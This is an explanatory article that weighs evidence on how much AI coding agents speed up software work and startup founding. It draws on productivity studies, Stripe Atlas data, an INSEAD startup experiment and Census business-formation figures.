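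In a company survey from November 2026, the typical technical employee reported saving nine hours a week with coding agents. For someone working 40 hours, that means working about 1.2 times as fast. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) notes that this figure leaves out the time people spend dealing with AI-generated material from colleagues. Some employees also said that writing instructions and checking results could take more time than the agent saved.

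Researchers measure different things, which helps explain why the results vary so much. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures related to productivity across the research on coding assistants, while a single study typically used five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but no simple figure holds everywhere.

The next table therefore mixes several kinds of speed-up. A factor below 1 means that people were slower with AI.

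| Study | What it measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Time per task, randomised | 0.84 |
| *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* | Tasks completed and time taken | No gain |
| METR, second trial, new programmers | Time per task, randomised | 1.04 |
| METR, second trial, returning programmers | Time per task, randomised | 1.22 |
| *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* | Hours saved, by employees' own estimate | about 1.2 |
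| Cui and colleagues | Tasks completed with code completion, randomised | 1.26 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Releases | 1.3 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Commits | 2.8 |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests, estimated effect of AI | 1.46 |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests, total increase | 2.09 |
| METR, survey | Value of work, by workers' own estimate | 1.4–2 |
| METR, survey | Speed, by workers' own estimate | 3 |
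| Kwa | Research per person at Anthropic, modelled | about 2.5 |
| METR, Claude Code sessions | Time saved on tasks done with AI | 1.5–13 |
| Altman's claim | Three months of one person's work in 17 minutes | 1,835 |

### How a factor of two and a factor of hundreds can both be true

Asana used Codex to remove an old testing tool about 130 times as fast as its engineers had expected, but such jobs are only part of a company's work. If they took up a tenth of a team's year, the whole year's work would go only about 1.1 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Jobs where the agent gets stuck also lower a company's average speedup.

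The speed-up also depends on which tasks one counts. METR (2026) distinguishes between the work people did before they had AI, the work they choose to do with it, and the value of what they produce. Suppose an engineer spends half of each day writing documents and half writing code, and AI makes only the coding 1,835 times as fast. The engineer can now finish the old daily workload in half a day, a speed-up of 2. But if the engineer still spends half the day coding, that day's output would have taken 918 days without AI, a speed-up of 918.

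The gain in value usually lies between the two, because people do the most useful work first. In METR's example, value depends equally on documents and code, and a 1,835-fold gain in coding would make the engineer's work about 43 times as valuable. That assumes a huge amount of code can make up for a shortage of documents. If code replaces other work as poorly as Demirer and colleagues estimate, the gain in value is only about 2.5-fold.

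METR uses "Cadillac tasks" to mean work that people do only because AI has made it quick, such as building an elaborate dashboard for data they could have read in a spreadsheet. In a small sample of one employee's pull requests, these tasks accounted for about 47% of the time the whole sample would have taken by hand. Counting all of those hours as savings overstates how useful AI was.

The time other people need to review code also limits the gain. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Two founders don't have to wait for reviewers, and they can even skip checking the code, which makes them look faster until something breaks.

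Extra work can be valuable, however. The man Altman met who had sold his software to 50 people probably wouldn't have paid engineers to write it. Comparing his time with theirs would give an enormous speed-up for a product that would otherwise not exist. His customers' willingness to pay is better evidence of the software's value than the hours AI saved.

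## Do startups now reach customers sooner, and are more being founded?

Startups seem to reach paying customers sooner than they did a few years ago, but only by days or weeks. Americans are also filing a record number of applications to start businesses. Most of that rise came during the pandemic, before AI could build much software, although applications have picked up again over the past year.

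### From incorporation to first payment

The payment company Stripe has some of the best data on young companies because it can see when their customers pay. Its Atlas service helps founders set up companies and handles one in five new Delaware C corporations, the legal form most American venture investors prefer. Carey, in *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025*, reports that 20% of Atlas startups charged their first customer within 30 days of incorporating in 2025, up from 8% in 2020.

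Among companies that took a payment within their first three months, the median time to the first payment fell from 38 days in 2024 to 34 in 2025. Among startups that reached $100,000 in revenue within six months, the time to reach it fell from 121 days to 108. Both groups were about 1.12 times as fast as before.

AI doesn't explain all of this. In January 2025, Atlas began letting companies accept payments before they received a tax number. Founders outside the United States had sometimes waited up to five months for one. About 44% of Atlas startups are based abroad, so the new rule could account for much of the change.

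The medians could also understate progress. They leave out every company that took longer than three months, so one that would once have needed five months and now needs two enters the sample as a slow case. They also count from incorporation, so if a founder builds the product in a day instead of four weeks and then incorporates, the saving doesn't appear. But even if all these companies had built their first versions within minutes, they would have spent nearly all of the 34 days on something else, such as finding somebody willing to pay.

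Revenue grew faster than the waiting time shrank. The median Atlas startup of 2025 took in 39% more in its first six months than its 2024 counterpart, and 56% more startups reached $100,000 in that time. Part of the second increase reflects a larger number of startups. SaaStr's *Stripe's Latest Data* puts the growth in Atlas incorporations at 41%, which would mean that the share reaching $100,000 rose by only about 11%. SaaStr also cites Stripe's annual letter as reporting that the number of companies reaching $10 million in annual recurring revenue within three months of launch doubled from a year earlier. That is remarkable growth in about the length of a YC batch, but such companies are rare, so we can't infer much about the typical founder from them.

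Stripe earns money when startups incorporate and take payments, so it has an interest in good news about them. But its figures come from real transactions, unlike most estimates of how much time AI saves. Stripe's chief executive, Collison, wrote in *Atlas Year* that he wasn't exactly sure how to explain the rise in early revenue, and offered AI and stablecoins (digital currencies tied to ordinary money) as the simplest guess.

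### Fewer people and a wider gap

More founders now work alone. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) reports that single-founder companies made up 63% of the C corporations Atlas set up early in the second quarter of 2026. According to Observer, Garry Tan of YC still considers co-founders ideal because they help each other through the stress, but he thinks AI has made strong solo founders more viable.

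Among solo startups incorporated in 2025, median revenue in the first six months was 23% lower than a year earlier, while revenue at the top tenth was 19% higher. A founder in the top tenth now earns about 61 times as much as the median founder, up from 34 times four years ago.

That 23% fall is hard to reconcile with the 39% rise for Atlas startups as a whole. Teams may have done far better than people working alone. The samples may also differ, since a review of 2025 written around the end of the year could count six full months of revenue only for companies founded in the first half. Either way, the median can fall even if AI helps every founder. This would happen if cheaper software development led many more people to start companies and most of these new founders sold little.

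Startups also wait longer before they hire. Carey cites data from Carta, a company that keeps share records for startups, showing that the average time to a first hire, among hires made within a year, has grown by nearly 49% since 2019. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* describes a study of nearly 95,000 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021. After ChatGPT came out, the startups most exposed to AI raised money and reached important milestones with about 3% fewer workers.

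According to Infobae, Altman said at Startup School in July that he had seen many people automate a whole startup with four people and access to computing power. A team of four is not unusually small for a company at that stage. Four was also the median team size in the largest experiment on AI and startups, whose participants had not yet learned to automate much.

### An experiment with 515 startups

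In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) followed 515 young companies through the AI Founder Sprint, an online accelerator at the business school INSEAD. Like a YC batch, the program lasted three months and gave founders a chance to pitch to investors. Slightly more than half of the companies already had a product on the market, and 55% had customers, according to Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*.

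Every company received about $25,000 in credits for AI services, access to leading models, and tools from OpenAI and others. Founders also attended a weekly three-hour technical class, which included building software by describing it to an AI. The researchers randomly chose 255 companies for an additional one-hour workshop on how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The remaining 260 spent that hour on conventional startup advice, such as how to define their ideal customer and test an idea.

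*Redesigning Workflows for AI* (Nielsen, 2026) describes some of the cases that the first group studied. At Ryz Labs, a founder gives the same product description to several coding tools, shows the best result to a user, and has AI rebuild a feature during the call so that the user can try it immediately. This changes the order of the work as much as its speed, because a founder who can produce three versions doesn't have to choose one before talking to anyone.

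| Outcome over ten weeks | Companies that studied how others had reorganised, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 8.8 instead of 6.1 |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Launching a product | 4.7 percentage points more likely |
| Gaining paying customers | 11 percentage points more likely |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less |

The 11-point difference is an 18% increase, which implies that about 72% of the companies in the first group had paying customers, compared with 61% in the second. Almost all the extra tasks were internal, such as building products and making financial models. The two groups did about the same amount of selling and met investors about equally often. This may be partly because the accelerator gave everyone the same introductions, but it is also what one would expect if AI speeds up only the work done at a computer.

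The revenue result is the most striking but also the least certain. Kim and colleagues found the largest gains among the top tenth of companies, so the average depends heavily on a few very successful ones. Ten weeks is also a short time to judge a business, and founders reported some of the data themselves. But only 1.6% of the companies dropped out, and because the researchers assigned the workshops at random, ambition or talent is unlikely to explain the difference.

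Because every company in the experiment had AI, the experiment measures the value of knowing where to use it, not how much it helps compared with having none. One hour a week of good examples nearly doubled revenue among companies with the same tools, which suggests that many founders were getting much less from AI than they could have. Altman's critics should consider this, because results from companies that haven't yet learned to use a tool may understate what it can do.

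But the 260 companies in the comparison group are a problem for the broadest reading of Altman's claim. They had leading models, generous credits and weekly training, yet about four in ten still had no paying customers by the end. The paper came out in March 2026, so they used older models than Codex has today. Better models would have given them better software sooner, but that alone seems unlikely to have brought customers to all of them.

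The experiment also produced individual successes. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* describes a startup that automated a chain of work from classifying documents to pricing bids without hiring any technical staff. Its founders got most of what Altman promises, though more slowly than he claims, going from no revenue to $40,000 and four paying customers during the ten-week programme.

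### Three million applications

Altman's prediction of the greatest boom in small businesses ever seen is about how many companies people start, not how quickly those companies move. Axios supported it by reporting more than 3 million new US businesses in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half in Census Bureau data going back to 2005.

The number is right, but it counts applications, which Axios described as businesses "formed". FRED's *Business Applications* (2026), a series the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes from the Census Bureau, gives monthly totals for March to June. Together with FRED's earlier figures for January and February, they come to about 3.09 million. Each is an application for an employer identification number, a tax number a business needs to pay staff and often to open a bank account. Filing one takes little effort, and some applicants never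 sell anything.

Few of the applicants are starting software companies. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) counted 531,423 applications that month. Only 2.4% were in the information sector, which includes software publishing. Another 16% were in professional services, which includes custom programming but also law firms and accountants. Retailers filed more applications than both sectors combined. A rise in retail applications isn't evidence about Codex, though AI may well help people open shops.

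The Census Bureau also publishes two narrower series. One counts "high-propensity" applications, which have features that often lead to hiring, such as a planned date for paying wages. The other counts applicants who become employers within about a year. The totals below are sums of the monthly figures for January to June of each year in FRED's *High-Propensity Business Applications* (2026) and *Spliced Business Formations Within Four Quarters* (2026).

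| January to June | High-propensity applications | Applicants who become employers within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 727,335 | 214,934 |
| 2019 | 657,349 | 141,518 |
| 2021 | 962,767 | 159,723 |
| 2022 | 853,275 | 149,585 |
| 2023 | 904,862 | 147,795 |
| 2025 | 829,640 | 141,140 (projected) |
| 2026 | 885,350 | 169,573 (projected) |

High-propensity applications were higher in 2021 and 2023 than in 2026. Of the increase between 2019 and 2026, 86% had already happened by the first half of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out and long before coding agents could build a whole app. Total applications followed a similar pattern, staying above 400,000 in every month since January 2022, according to Finney (2026) in *The Receipts // Census Bureau Business Formation Statistics*. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* objects that AI can't have caused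 a boom that began before it.

It could still have caused the latest part of the boom. From April to June 2025, Americans filed 7% more applications than in the same months three years earlier. In those months of 2026, they filed 16% more than in 2025. During that last year, coding agents also became good enough to build a small app alone. The timing fits Altman's prediction, but it would also fit other explanations, such as people starting businesses because they couldn't find jobs.

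The number of applicants expected to hire rose even faster, by 20% in a year. This figure supports Altman more than any other in the Census data, but it is a projection. The actual counts end in December 2023, according to FRED's *Business Formations Within Four Quarters* (2026). For later months, the Census Bureau uses what applicants wrote on their forms to estimate how many will hire. High-propensity applications rose by only 7% over the same year, so the projection is right only if a larger share of applicants go on to hire. Between 2019 and 2023, when actual counts are available, high-propensity applications rose by 38% and new employers by just 4%.

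The projection is that about a fifth fewer applicants from the first half of 2026 will become employers within a year than did in 2005. Even that number of employers may be too high if AI lets founders manage without staff, because the projection relies on how earlier applicants behaved. But in that case a low count of new employers wouldn't refute Altman, because the man who sold his software to 50 people might never be counted among them, however well he did. Altman also said that the boom was about to happen, so it could still come.

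*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) compares industries, which helps to separate the effect of AI from whatever raised applications everywhere. It measures each industry's exposure to AI by how often people ask Anthropic's Claude for help with the tasks that industry's workers do. After ChatGPT's release, startup formation in the more exposed industries rose by 20% relative to the less exposed ones. The new companies had about 25% fewer employees, but there were enough of them to raise total employment in new firms by 7%.

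The difference between industries appeared in the first quarter of 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, when AI models could write fragments of code but not whole products. Cheaper programming therefore can't explain much of the early rise. Many founders were probably responding to a new market instead, and Bena and colleagues found that a growing share of the startups sold new AI products and services. This is good evidence that AI has led people to start companies, though it doesn't show how quickly they built anything.

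### The "idea guy"

Altman thinks the biggest change is in who can start a company. He told Axios that Silicon Valley used to laugh at the "idea guy", who had a plan for a business but no way to build it. Now, he said, anyone who wants a company has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise".

The INSEAD experiment offers him some support. According to Nielsen, founders without technical training also gained, and the startup that reached $40,000 didn't have to hire technical staff. A person who knows an industry well but can't program is much better placed to start a company than they were five years ago.

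So far, though, the people taking advantage of AI look more like programmers than idea guys. Bena and colleagues found that founders in exposed industries increasingly came from occupations where people use AI heavily, and programmers are among the heaviest users. These founders emphasised technical skills over fundraising and dealmaking when describing themselves. Most of the data on founders end in 2024, when building a product with AI still took considerable skill, so this may already be changing.

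Axios added a "reality check" to its own story, arguing that most people are doers rather than dreamers and don't feel they have the time or AI skills to start a company on the side. In its experience, AI makes a real difference to a very small percentage of people, those who have ideas or like solving problems and are also in a position to act. Axios offered no data for this, but it has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI, so it had little to gain by playing down Altman's case.

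An earlier experiment suggests that access to AI isn't enough to improve a business's results. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who were doing poorly at the start benefited less than those who were doing well. GPT-4 is an old model and it only gave advice, so a coding agent might help more. But a faster agent doesn't make it easier for someone running a struggling business to judge which suggestions are worth following.

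### When everybody is fast

If every founder can do three months of work in 17 minutes, the figure Altman gave in Chapel Hill, a working first version no longer sets a company apart. Altman seems to agree. In November 2026 he warned that when an idea looks too obvious, many people will try to build it at the same time, according to La República's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI, revela por qué la inteligencia artificial abrió* (2026). He advised founders to look for opportunities that seem unattractive at first but could turn out extraordinarily well.

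The crowding had already started at the event where he made the seven-minute remark. Someone who attended Startup School found that one in four people they spoke to was working on a "secure sandbox for AI" or some variation of it, according to notes published by the law firm Fredrikson (2026). This is one person's count from chance conversations at a conference full of people who follow the same news, but it illustrates the problem. All of those founders can now build a prototype quickly, so customers will choose among them for other reasons.

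Altman's advice to start the most ambitious company one can think of is a sensible response to this, because a harder product takes longer to copy. But it also takes longer to build, so a founder who follows the advice gives up some of the speed Altman advertised. The advice makes most sense if the three months of work that Codex makes easy are no longer worth much on their own.

Very small markets may also help founders avoid competition, because few rivals would bother to enter them. The man with 50 customers found such a market, but each customer pays him about $6,000 a year. If an agent can produce similar software in minutes, some customers may eventually use one to make their own, or a competitor may offer the same thing for $600 a year. Most of the benefit of cheap software would then go to the customers. He can protect his income only with something the agent doesn't supply, such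 as his knowledge of the task or his customers' trust.

People also don't get more time to try products when more are released. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps have multiplied but their total use hasn't risen, and the falling median revenue of solo founders fits the same pattern. As building fast becomes common, knowing how to reach customers becomes more valuable. Marc Lou, who has founded 34 startups alone, told Stripe that the solo founders who succeed will build very fast with AI and work out how to reach customers through social media.

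The Next Web argued that nobody had yet produced the evidence needed to settle the matter: how many of these new businesses survive a year, how much they earn, and whether their customers keep paying. Stripe has partial data on solo startups incorporated in 2022 and 2023. At those with middling revenue, only 8% of the first month's customers came back the next month, compared with nearly 30% at the most successful ones. Stripe needed two years of revenue from each company to make the comparison, so the same figures can't exist before September 2028 for companies started with Codex in early September 2026, when Altman spoke in Chapel Hill.
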